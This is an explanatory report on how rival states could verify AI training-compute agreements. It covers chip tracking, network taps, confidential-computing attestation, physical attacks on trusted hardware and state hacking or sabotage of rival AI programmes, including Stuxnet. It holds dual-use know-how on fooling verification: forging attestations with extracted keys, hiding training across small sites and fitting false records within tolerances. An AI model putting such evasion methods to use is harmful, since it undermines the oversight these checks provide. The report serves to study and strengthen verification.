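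Manufacturers could also build chips that slow down or stop unless they receive regular licences, which would make a hidden cluster useless. But whoever issued the licences could shut down the other country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues mention a milder version in which the verifier sees every licence but cannot refuse one.

A network tap copies data as it passes along a cable. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but chip makers often build those links into the same package as the chip, so tapping them would require redesigning the hardware. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss more of the traffic.

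Analog sensors can help account for chip time. Suppose the company's site has 120,000 chips, which provide 10.8 million chip-days (one chip working for one day) over a 90-day quarter. The declared run uses 5.8 million, so other declared work has to account for the remaining 5 million. If the power readings and their analysis could be wrong by 2 per cent, 216,000 chip-days might go unexplained, enough for about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, or less than a tenth of the threshold. Fourteen such sites could hide a full threshold-sized run in one quarter, provided the company could train one model across them all. A 2 per cent margin of error may therefore be too large for a whole country, even if it is harmless at one site.

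Methods that depend on people, such as whistleblowing, need no new technology. The technical report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors at OpenAI, and the report on Google's Gemini lists 1,254. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If only ten people knew, it would be under 10 per cent. Strictly limiting who knows each research secret, as a protection against spies, would therefore also leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Using AI systems to do the work of engineers would reduce their number too.

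Interviews have the same weakness, since a small, loyal group may be able to lie consistently. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detection would help but advise against developing it, because governments could abuse it. National intelligence can work without the other side's consent, but no agreement limits what spies collect.

### Looking for chips instead of buildings

Inspectors can learn little about a hidden cluster by visiting the declared site. About 16,000 chips like those in the example could complete a threshold-sized run in six months. That is roughly 1 per cent of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that NVIDIA would ship in 2024, according to one forecast.

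A government banned from large training runs could spread one over many small sites, perhaps with only 5,000 chips each, and satellites might miss all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking the chips. Few factories make advanced chips, so monitors could count new chips as they leave the factory and check random samples until the end of the chips' lives. Chips already in use would be harder to find, and monitors would depend on declarations, sales records and inspections.

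A chip could also report its approximate location by answering signals from several servers around the world. The time each answer takes sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. This reveals less than a site visit does, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from elsewhere and make the chip appear to be there.

### A test on secrets that neither side reveals

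Suppose the agreement also required large models to pass a test of whether they help people make biological weapons. The American government would want to keep its questions secret, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass. The company would want to keep its weights secret. With confidential computing, they could run the test in the following steps:

1. Both sides examine the program that will run the test and agree that its only output will be "pass" or "fail".
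2. The company encrypts its weights, and the American government encrypts its questions.
3. A chip loads the program and signs an attestation that identifies the software it is running.
4. Each side compares the attestation with the agreed program. If they match, it releases the key to its own data to that program on that chip.
5. The chip decrypts the data in protected memory, which even its owner should be unable to read, and runs the test.
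6. The chip signs the result, which confirms that it came from the agreed program.

The company never sees the questions, so it may suspect that they are designed to extract secrets. Baker and colleagues answer that the program can restrict the test, for example by allowing it to query the model but not read individual weights.

If someone defeats the chip's security, both sides lose their protection. A trusted cluster relies on physical security instead. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results, while the prover controls the space around them, so it can stop secrets from leaving. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues outline, the prover would do the following:

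- block radio signals, possibly with a metal enclosure around the room;
- control every cable and supervise the operators;
- search people for storage devices as they leave;
- check how much data leaves the room, and what it contains.

A bribed guard could still smuggle something out, but a developer already takes that risk in its own buildings.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes checking AI limits in a neutral data centre. The parties would build and secure it together, and neither could read the data inside. They would also have to agree on its location, since the host government could seize the building if the agreement collapsed.

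If the company trained its model on Chinese chips, American operators might not want to rely on the same chips for the check. They could convert the training program to run on chips they trust, but the results would match only approximately. Imitating the original chips in software would avoid this mismatch, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it costs about 10,000 times as much as running the program normally.

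### From declaration to verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that could check a company's training run without needing a chip that both sides trust. Before the run, the company declares the run's date, place and size. It also hands over hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its training code and starting weights, which commit it to those files without revealing them.

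During the run, taps calculate hashes of the data moving through the site and send only the hashes to the verifier. The company stores the underlying data. Each side supplies its own simple taps and compares their hashes with those from the other side's taps, so neither has to trust equipment made by its rival. Physical guards and random inspections protect the installation.

The verifier then picks short periods of the run at random, and the company has to bring the stored data for those periods into an isolated room. A program there confirms that the data match the earlier hashes. It then repeats the calculation from the weights at the start of each period and checks that the result matches the weights at the end.

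The 58-day run lasts 83,520 minutes. Suppose the verifier picks 30 of them. If the company had faked a tenth of the run, the sample would miss every fake minute about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). If it had faked 1 per cent, the sample would probably miss it, but faking that little would hardly change the size of the run. Repeating 30 minutes of work by 100,000 chips takes 50,000 chip-hours, or about two days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 equally fast chips.

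Storage could be a bigger burden than computing. Saving a copy of a trillion-weight model for every minute would take more than 83 petabytes (83,000 terabytes). The parties could avoid most of this if the verifier chose each minute to check shortly after it ended, so that the company could delete the other copies.

Large clusters also rarely repeat a calculation to the last digit, because the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding. The program has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to fit a false record within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues think extra tests could catch such forgeries, but they list designing them as unfinished work.

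A perfect match confirms only that the declared training took place. The verifier still needs the taps and sensors to rule out other work at the site, and chip records to look for hidden clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a similar system of hashes and also leaves open how to judge whether the declared work obeys a rule.

If everything matches, the secretariat reports that it has found no violation. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a hardware fault can look like an attempt to cheat. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it made 2 million checks a day and one in a million failed by accident, it would produce two false alarms daily, or more than 700 a year. A cheater could dismiss a real detection as another false alarm, and a nervous government could mistake a fault for a breach.

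The parties would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe steps, from a request for an explanation to a focused investigation and a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Daley insists on checks during the training run, because finding a violation after the company has trained and copied its model is too late to warn anyone.

### What 10,000 answers can reveal

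A "pass" or "fail" answer reveals at most one bit of information, so 10,000 answers reveal at most 10,000 bits. A terabyte of model weights contains 8 trillion bits. A dishonest verifier who used every answer to steal the weights would therefore get at most one part in 800 million. At one answer a second, stealing the whole file would take more than 250,000 years.

Some secrets are much smaller than a model, though. Ten thousand bits can hold 1,250 characters of text, or 39 encryption keys of 256 bits each. If a dishonest test could read a key, it could leak the key one bit at a time by producing a "fail" whenever the next bit was 1. A company that complies would have a good chance of noticing, because it would expect to pass almost every test. Baker and colleagues recommend comparing what leaves the cluster with what the prover expected to leave.

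The arithmetic also assumes that only the answers get out. If a test takes longer for some models than for others, an observer can learn something about a model from how long its test takes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. According to the paper, outsiders could still observe details such as the timing of responses, the number of tokens the model used for hidden reasoning, and the dates of model updates. Commercial customers already see much of this, but a government might learn more from it.

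Declarations can reveal a programme's pace in even fewer bits. Identifying a day of the year takes fewer than nine bits, and placing a run in one of 16 size classes takes four. Suppose a company declares runs in January, September and the following May, each three times as large as the one before. A rival would expect the next run in January, at 27 times the size of the first. If that month passed without a declaration, the rival might infer that the company had run into trouble.

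Rounding the figures or delaying the reports would hide some of this information, but would also weaken the early warning that Daley's agreement is meant to provide. Encryption could not hide each country's pace from the other, because the two would be sharing that information deliberately. Confidential computing and trusted clusters can only limit what else they reveal in the process.

### Trials and prototypes

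In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests without the usual exchange of secrets. The participants had chosen to work together, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the method would work between hostile governments.

Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He thinks this work provides a way to test designs, but does not show that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a state.

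*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) presents a prototype called CORDE. It lets a user's data leave a protected machine only after the software has recorded exactly what will be sent, to whom and why. The user can read this record, and any tampering with it would show. On an NVIDIA H100 chip, recording this information made a set of tasks for AI agents take about 0.5 per cent longer.

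CORDE protects users of commercial AI services, but an inspected company would want a similar record of everything that left its site. Daley asks for this kind of evidence. The 0.5 per cent figure measures delay and does not measure how well the system resists attack.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines analog sensor recordings of the electric current that an NVIDIA H200 chip draws. The recordings cover training, serving users and work unrelated to AI. They also include training hidden within periods that the operator had declared as serving users, which is the case an inspector would most want to catch. A data centre would have thousands of chips, and its operator might disguise their power use.

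Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace some trusted clusters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides existing systems by what they prove. Some show that a particular model produced a particular answer, while others confirm every step of training or one property of it. Proving every step takes a lot of computation. A less demanding kind of proof shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, and the computation it needs does not grow with the length of training. But it would be of little use for a compute threshold, because two models can reach the same score after very different amounts of training. Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature.

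Ordinary commercial practice falls far short of these designs. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model a provider had tested was the one it served to customers. If an agreement required safety tests, a government would have the same difficulty checking a rival's products unless it had access to more than public documents and an ordinary account.

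### How soon rivals could rely on these checks

Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they are still hopeful because physical access can often replace immature technology. For instance, inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately, while secure location reporting would require better chips.

They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to send text to users but too slow for the constant exchange of updates that large training runs need. At 100 megabits a second, one terabyte of updates would take about 22 hours to leave the group. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. This limit would suit a ban on large training runs better than Daley's agreement,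 which permits them. It would work less well if developers learned to train with fewer exchanges.

Letting inspectors in, instead of relying on technology, is a solution mainly for governments that already badly want an agreement. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assume that governments do. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. A government that considered this danger remote would have less reason to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing the tests for them. Even a perfectly secure test could therefore give a misleading result.

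Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about data centres. They conclude that states cannot yet verify detailed rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that training methods will improve rapidly and that training can be spread over many sites with little loss of efficiency. They think engineers might build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months.

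Baker and colleagues expect longer delays, partly because they give more weight to the task of analyzing a tap's data. Engineers may be able to build a tap quickly, but nobody has a complete method for using its data to prove that the cluster did only the declared work. They expect cheats to find ways around the technical layers until such problems are solved.

Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying limits on AI in weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years. A data centre stays in one place, where monitors can watch its cables and power supply, but a drone moves, may operate without a connection, and carries other military secrets that its owner will not show a rival. An agreement could therefore cover the data centre where a military model was trained but leave the model's use in a weapon largely unchecked.

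Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring could prove compliance without exposing other secrets when the adversary is a state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The trials so far fit Daley's caution better, because they involved willing partners, narrow tasks or small amounts of hardware. But they do not rule out that a large, well-funded effort could build the tools Harack describes.

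Governments don't have to resolve this disagreement before they start. The least reliable check limits the whole system, so early spending on tracking chips could improve an agreement more than perfecting the tests inside a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues also consider declaring who owns the chips less sensitive than declaring how the owners use them, so the two countries could begin by comparing chip inventories while engineers worked on the other checks.

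## Attacks on the verification equipment

Two governments can use network taps, sensors and signing chips to verify that a training run obeyed an agreement only if they both trust the equipment. Suppose the United States and China adopt the agreement Daley describes, and American inspectors want to install taps in a Chinese company's data centre. The company fears that the taps will copy its secrets or let the US government shut down its chips, while the inspectors fear that the company will rig the taps to report a permitted run regardless of what the chips are doing.

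### Why neither side can supply the device alone

If American engineers build the taps, the inspectors can trust the readings, but the company cannot rule out a hidden transmitter. It has good reason to worry, because American operatives reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations. Having Chinese engineers build the taps would ease that worry, but the inspectors may then see only what the company wants them to see.

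In nuclear arms control, the host "certifies" that a device is safe to have on its site, and the inspectors "authenticate" it, meaning they confirm that it is genuine and works as agreed. These checks conflict. Inspectors who take a device home to authenticate it could add something before they bring it back, and a host that keeps the device could alter it between visits.

The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras, had the same problem with aircraft. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the treaty allowed only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and that the host could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own aircraft instead. However, a camera is much easier to inspect than a chip with billions of transistors.

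Building the device together doesn't fully solve the problem either. Bucknall and colleagues warn that one side's engineers could slip in a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that later lets their government fake compliance.

### What an attestation depends on

An attestation replaces some of this trust in people with trust in a chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software it loads at launch and signs the result, and that a chain of signatures leads back to the manufacturer. On a server with NVIDIA's AI chips, a remote verifier needs two signed reports, one from the central processor and one from the AI chip.

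| What the verifier relies on | What an attacker who compromises it can do | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A secret key in the chip | Sign false statements about any software, which look exactly like true ones | Cancel the key, and replace the chip if the key is permanent |
| Approved firmware | Make a genuine chip sign a false measurement or leak protected data | Install a corrected version and reject reports from older ones, unless the flaw is in permanent memory |
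| An honest manufacturer | Vouch for chips that have no protection, approve malicious firmware or build in a backdoor | None within the system, so the verifier needs other evidence |

Of these, the manufacturer is the hardest for rivals to trust. China has to trust an American company if the data centre uses NVIDIA chips, and the US has the same problem with Chinese chips. A chip's designer can normally also approve new firmware, so Baker and colleagues conclude that the parties would need a secure way to cancel the designer's keys. They add that firmware which measures itself can report false measurements, so inspectors might have to examine the physical memory that stores the firmware.

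Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware, according to Baker and colleagues. NVIDIA's version is proprietary and so complex that outsiders struggle to inspect it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

### Attacks on confidential computing, 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on the server processors that most confidential computing relies on. Each used a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard.

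| Attack | Researchers' universities | Access needed | Equipment cost | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Brief physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with an older type of memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Recent Intel and AMD servers |

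The Battering RAM price comes from KU Leuven. According to SecurityWeek, some of the same researchers had already broken AMD's protections with $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap took under 45 minutes to obtain a key that could sign false attestations. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) shows that hobbyists can assemble it from second-hand parts.

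TEE.fail matters most for AI. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. Because the AI chip's security depended on the processor beside it, they could then present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking into an NVIDIA chip. This let them pass NVIDIA's check while their AI work ran without any protection.

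The makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Replying to the two earlier attacks, Intel said that a feature of its newer processors gives additional protection against Battering RAM, and advised customers to check how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. NVIDIA's design is also not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe its internal connections. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says a software update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

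This position is defensible in ordinary cloud computing, where customers choose a provider partly because it guards its buildings. In an inspection, the suspect has physical access. The Chinese company owns the servers and can work on them undisturbed, and state laboratories could help if the Chinese government wanted the cheating to succeed. The company could forge a record of what its chips had run. In a confidential safety test, it could also obtain the secret American questions, because the American government would release the key to them after seeing a valid attestation. The company's weights would be safer, since they are in its own building. If the test took place on American premises, the weights would be at risk instead of the questions.

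An extracted key can sign false reports for any number of machines, so extracting one might be enough. The verifier could make this harder by keeping a register that ties each key to a particular server at a known site. An attacker would then need a key from each server whose reports it wanted to fake. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of confidential computing are adopting similar lists. A site with 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If extracting each key took 45 minutes, ten technicians working eight hours a day would need nearly four months to attack them all, which would deter a small company but probably not a state.

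*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a study published in May 2026, describes how software alone can extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret, so a machine with old, insecure firmware could pass as an updated one. The attack concerns one generation of AMD's processors, and Milan is not an AI chip. But a camera or seal that would reveal tampering with the motherboard would not detect a software attack.

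Newer proposals for attesting AI models often have the same weaknesses. *PAL*M* (2026), for instance, proposes a way to attest properties of large models, but it assumes that NVIDIA's H100 hardware is trustworthy and does not address physical attacks. That may be enough for a company and its regulator, but an arms-control agreement would need a method that does not depend on trusting the hardware and that accounts for physical attacks.

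### The cameras at Karaj

Iran has alleged that inspectors' equipment helped saboteurs. On 23 June 2021, someone attacked a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had four cameras there, which Iran removed after the attack. The IAEA reported that one was destroyed and another badly damaged, and that the destroyed camera's storage medium was missing.

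Iranian officials said they were investigating whether the saboteurs had used the cameras, and for months they refused to let the IAEA install new ones. The IAEA rejected the idea, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, called it absurd. Iran offered no public evidence. Under an interim arrangement that began in February 2021, the recordings stayed in Iran and the IAEA could not view them, which makes it harder to explain how an attacker could have obtained the pictures. The arrangement does not rule out a hidden transmitter, which would worry any host country.

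On 15 December 2021 the two sides agreed that Iranian security and judicial officials could examine a sample camera in the presence of inspectors, and that the IAEA would then install new cameras, which it did that month. In January 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it was moving the work to Isfahan, and in June, in a separate dispute, it had the agency's cameras removed from several sites. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA reported that two buildings at Karaj had been destroyed.

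Whether or not the accusation was true, it damaged the monitoring by helping to leave the workshop without IAEA cameras for about six months. Examining a sample camera was a sensible way to end the dispute, but Iran could learn nothing certain from it about the four cameras that had been in the workshop during the attack, or about others of the same model.

### China's questions about the H20

In 2025 China raised the same fear about American chips, although no inspection agreement was involved. On 31 July its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with American export limits. The United States had stopped sales of the H20 to China in April and said in July that they could resume.

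The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly said that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches", and argued that adding them would help hackers. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20. They may also have had a commercial motive, since China wants its companies to use domestic chips.

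The American proposals were real, but they did not show that the H20 contained anything hidden. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore such features. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of the year, but NVIDIA said in December that it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

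Location checks rely on response times, so their precision depends on where the servers are. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An answer that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip was outside mainland China, but a fast answer to a server in Hong Kong would not show whether the chip was there or across the border in Shenzhen.

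Such a check cannot turn a chip off. From Beijing's point of view, though, a foreign power controls the function, and a later update might make the chip stop working anywhere it isn't allowed to be. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers with AI chips, to catch smugglers. The devices were not part of the chips, but the report would have made American assurances harder to believe.

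An arms-control agreement might use location checks for a purpose both the United States and China accept, such as finding undeclared clusters. But if the checks are first used to enforce American export controls, Chinese engineers will by then have years of practice in defeating them, and Chinese officials will have publicly called them a threat.

### The NSA's warning about cryptography

Attestations, seals on files and encrypted records all depend on mathematical operations that nobody knows how to reverse quickly. Arab News reports that in December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, warned that AI companies had told it of "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in use. The NSA called these discoveries and the expected arrival of quantum computers a significant threat. It urged the operators of sensitive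 military and intelligence networks to move faster to "post-quantum" methods, which should resist attacks by both conventional and quantum computers.

A joint statement from the NSA and two other government bodies, however, said the AI advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The British government also saw no imminent risk to everyday encryption. Anthropic had published a theoretical finding earlier that week, but Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes an American official as saying the warning concerned a different discovery. The official would not name the companies behind it, and the public statements do not identify the affected systems. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that Anthropic's method could help a quantum computer attack even post-quantum encryption, though the threat is largely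 hypothetical for now.

The attestation keys on Intel's processors use elliptic-curve signatures, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Experts already expected quantum computers to threaten a widely used group of elliptic-curve methods within a few years. It is not public whether the new discovery affects these methods. Anyone who could forge the signatures could produce false attestations without touching a server, and the register of keys would no longer help.

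Weaker encryption would expose secrets that the parties have already stored. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. An inspection system would give them a lot to collect, such as network recordings, test questions and model weights on their way to a neutral site. Weights may be worth little if a rival can read them only five years later, but old test questions about biological weapons could still be dangerous, and old records could reveal how a country organises its military computing.

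Weaker signatures would also make old evidence easier to dispute. A government shown a signed record of a violation could claim that its rival had forged the record after the signature method became insecure. The parties could reduce this risk by signing old records again with a stronger method before the old one fails, and by each keeping a copy. They would also have to use strong hashes, because a cheat that could make two different files with the same hash could commit to one training program and show inspectors the other. Nothing in the public warning suggests that current hashes have this weakness.

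Replacements that protect against quantum computers already exist. A March 2026 presentation by Stern lists the methods that the NSA approves, including special signatures for firmware and hashes for the process that checks software as a chip starts. In October the NSA announced further measures to protect US national security systems against quantum computers (NSA, *News & Highlights*, 2026). Chips are harder to upgrade than websites because the first code a chip runs is often in permanent memory. If that code accepts only an old type of signature, the owner may have to replace the chip. The NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately, which would also be a reasonable rule for old verification equipment.

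### Designs that both sides can examine

Baker and colleagues recommend keeping verification devices separate from AI chips and making them as simple as possible. A simple tap has fewer places to hide a backdoor. Both countries would examine, publish and use the same design, perhaps after developing it together. Bucknall and colleagues suggest offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

Public scrutiny of the equipment's design could help a great deal. One expert told Baker and colleagues of a hardware security laboratory that does 90 per cent of its testing on open designs, because they are much easier to study. But an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may value it more than any reward for reporting it, and keep it for later use. The agency has less reason to keep the flaw secret if both countries use identical devices, since the rival might find it and use it too. That does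 not apply to a backdoor that works only for whoever knows a secret code.

To check that a factory followed the published design, specialists can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the agreed layout. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so this is slow unless several teams work at once on copies of the same chip. A match shows that the chip follows the design, but finding a backdoor in the design itself requires a separate review. For AI chips, that review would reveal valuable trade secrets, although Baker and colleagues note reports that many of them have already been stolen.

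### Choosing devices at random

Stripping a chip destroys it, so inspectors can examine only some of the devices. Random selection keeps the supplier from knowing which ones to leave untampered. It also eases the conflict over custody, because each country can take randomly chosen devices home to dismantle while the rest stay under both countries' seals.

If a proportion p of the devices has been altered and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1 per cent have been altered and inspectors check 300, that chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. This assumes that inspectors recognise an altered device when they see it.

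| Devices altered | Devices checked | Chance of detection if every check works | Chance if each check recognises half of altered devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 300 | 95 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 300 | 26 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 3,000 | 95 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 300 | 3 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

A larger sample does not help if the checks cannot recognise the alteration at all. The cost of destroying samples need not be an obstacle. Destroying 300 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, compared with $3 billion for all the chips at a site with 100,000 of them, and simple taps should be much cheaper than chips.

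Random sampling helps the inspectors more than the company they are inspecting. To hide a tenth of the activity at its site, the company might have to rig about a tenth of the taps, and checking only 30 at random would expose this about 96 per cent of the time. A spy, however, may need only one altered device in the right place. If one of 100,000 taps has a hidden transmitter, checking 300 gives the company a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. The company would do better to restrict communication from every tap by keeping the taps off the internet, shielding them against radio signals and limiting how much data leaves the site. These measures would also make it much harder to send a remote shutdown command.

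### Seals and independent layers

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened a device, but does not stop them. It would help against attacks like TEE.fail, which need access to the inside of a server. Inspectors still have to return and examine the seals, and could check a random sample on each visit. Servers also break down, which gives technicians a legitimate reason to open them, so the parties would need to record repairs on camera or let inspectors attend. The host would escort the inspectors, as in nuclear inspections.

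The layers of evidence that Baker and colleagues describe give the most protection if they fail for unrelated reasons. If the company had a 20 per cent chance of fooling the taps and, independently, the same chance of fooling the power sensors, it would have only a 4 per cent chance of fooling both. Equipment from different makers can still share a weakness. Intel and AMD are competitors, yet all three physical attacks exploited the same design choice, a form of memory encryption that turns identical data into identical scrambled text. Two devices that use the same signature method could likewise fail at the same time, but a power meter that an inspector reads in person does not need a signature.

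## Spying on and sabotaging rival AI programmes without a treaty

A government that has no agreement with its rival, or does not trust the one it has, can hack the rival's AI developers to learn how advanced their work is. The same access may let it slow that work down. Intelligence services have spied on and sabotaged other targets in this way for years, and some strategists now think the threat of sabotage could restrain AI powers without a treaty.

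### What the United States and China have done to each other

The best-established case is the US National Security Agency's hacking of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA, reported by the New York Times and Der Spiegel in March 2014, showed that the agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters and could read executives' email and some product source code. The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei worked with the Chinese army, and hoped to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the countries that bought it. The White House replied that it did not pass intelligence to American companies to help them compete, but did not deny the break-in.

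Chinese officials made two prominent accusations against the NSA in 2025. In April, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list for attacks on the Asian Winter Games and on infrastructure in the surrounding province. In October, the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had used 42 hacking tools against the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. China published a technical account of the October case, but outsiders cannot check the records behind it. The United States has confirmed neither accusation, and both remain unproven, though the Huawei documents make them easier to believe.

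American accusations against China vary in the same way. The Justice Department has set out some evidence in court documents, including when it seized the Nanjing contractor's hacking platforms in August 2026. Lee adds that this group broke into Department of Energy laboratories in September 2024. Those laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and several design nuclear weapons. Court documents give one side's account until a judge or jury has tested them.

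In February 2024 American and allied agencies said that another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had been inside some American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. These networks held little worth stealing, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China publicly denies this, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting.

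There is no well-documented public case of one state sabotaging another's AI development. Such sabotage might not look like hacking. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that a rival could stir up existing local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects they need.

### Stuxnet

The main precedent for slowing a rival's programme with software is Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's centrifuges at Natanz. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together. Most specialists accept this, though neither country has officially admitted it.

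A centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The control system at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet travelled on USB sticks and on the computers of Iranian contractors. It did nothing unless it found Siemens controllers connected to particular motors in a particular arrangement. An early version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. A later one raised their speed from the usual 1,064 turns a second to 1,410 for fifteen minutes, waited about a month, then slowed them almost to a stop for fifty minutes. The centrifuges often broke anyway, which helped to hide the sabotage.

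Inspectors' counts suggest that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. How long this delayed the programme is still disputed. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing, and that the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. This growth makes a two-year delay harder to accept, although Iran might have expanded faster without Stuxnet.

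Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The American oil company Chevron later said that its network had also been infected. Because the program acted only on one arrangement of equipment, most victims only had to remove it. But its spread revealed the operation and allowed anyone to study the code.

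### A centrifuge plant and a training cluster

Iran had to build and install a new centrifuge for each one it lost to sabotage, but an AI developer whose training run crashes can resume from the last saved copy of the weights. If the developer has also stored copies elsewhere, the model can survive even if the site is destroyed.

Developers save their progress often during training because large clusters fail often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours, yet the cluster still did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time. A saboteur who caused one more crash a day would barely slow the training and would probably go unnoticed.

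The table shows how several kinds of attack would affect the earlier example of a 58-day run on 100,000 chips, if the developer saves the weights every hour and needs half an hour to restart. A crash would then delay the run by one hour on average.

| Attack | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| One crash a day | 60 to 61 days |
| Twelve crashes a day | 116 days |
| Destruction of 11 per cent of the chips at the start, with no spares | 65 days |
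| Hidden corruption from day 20, discovered on day 40 | 78 days, if the developer kept a clean copy from day 20 |
| Destruction of the site's main transformers | Possibly years, unless the run can move elsewhere |

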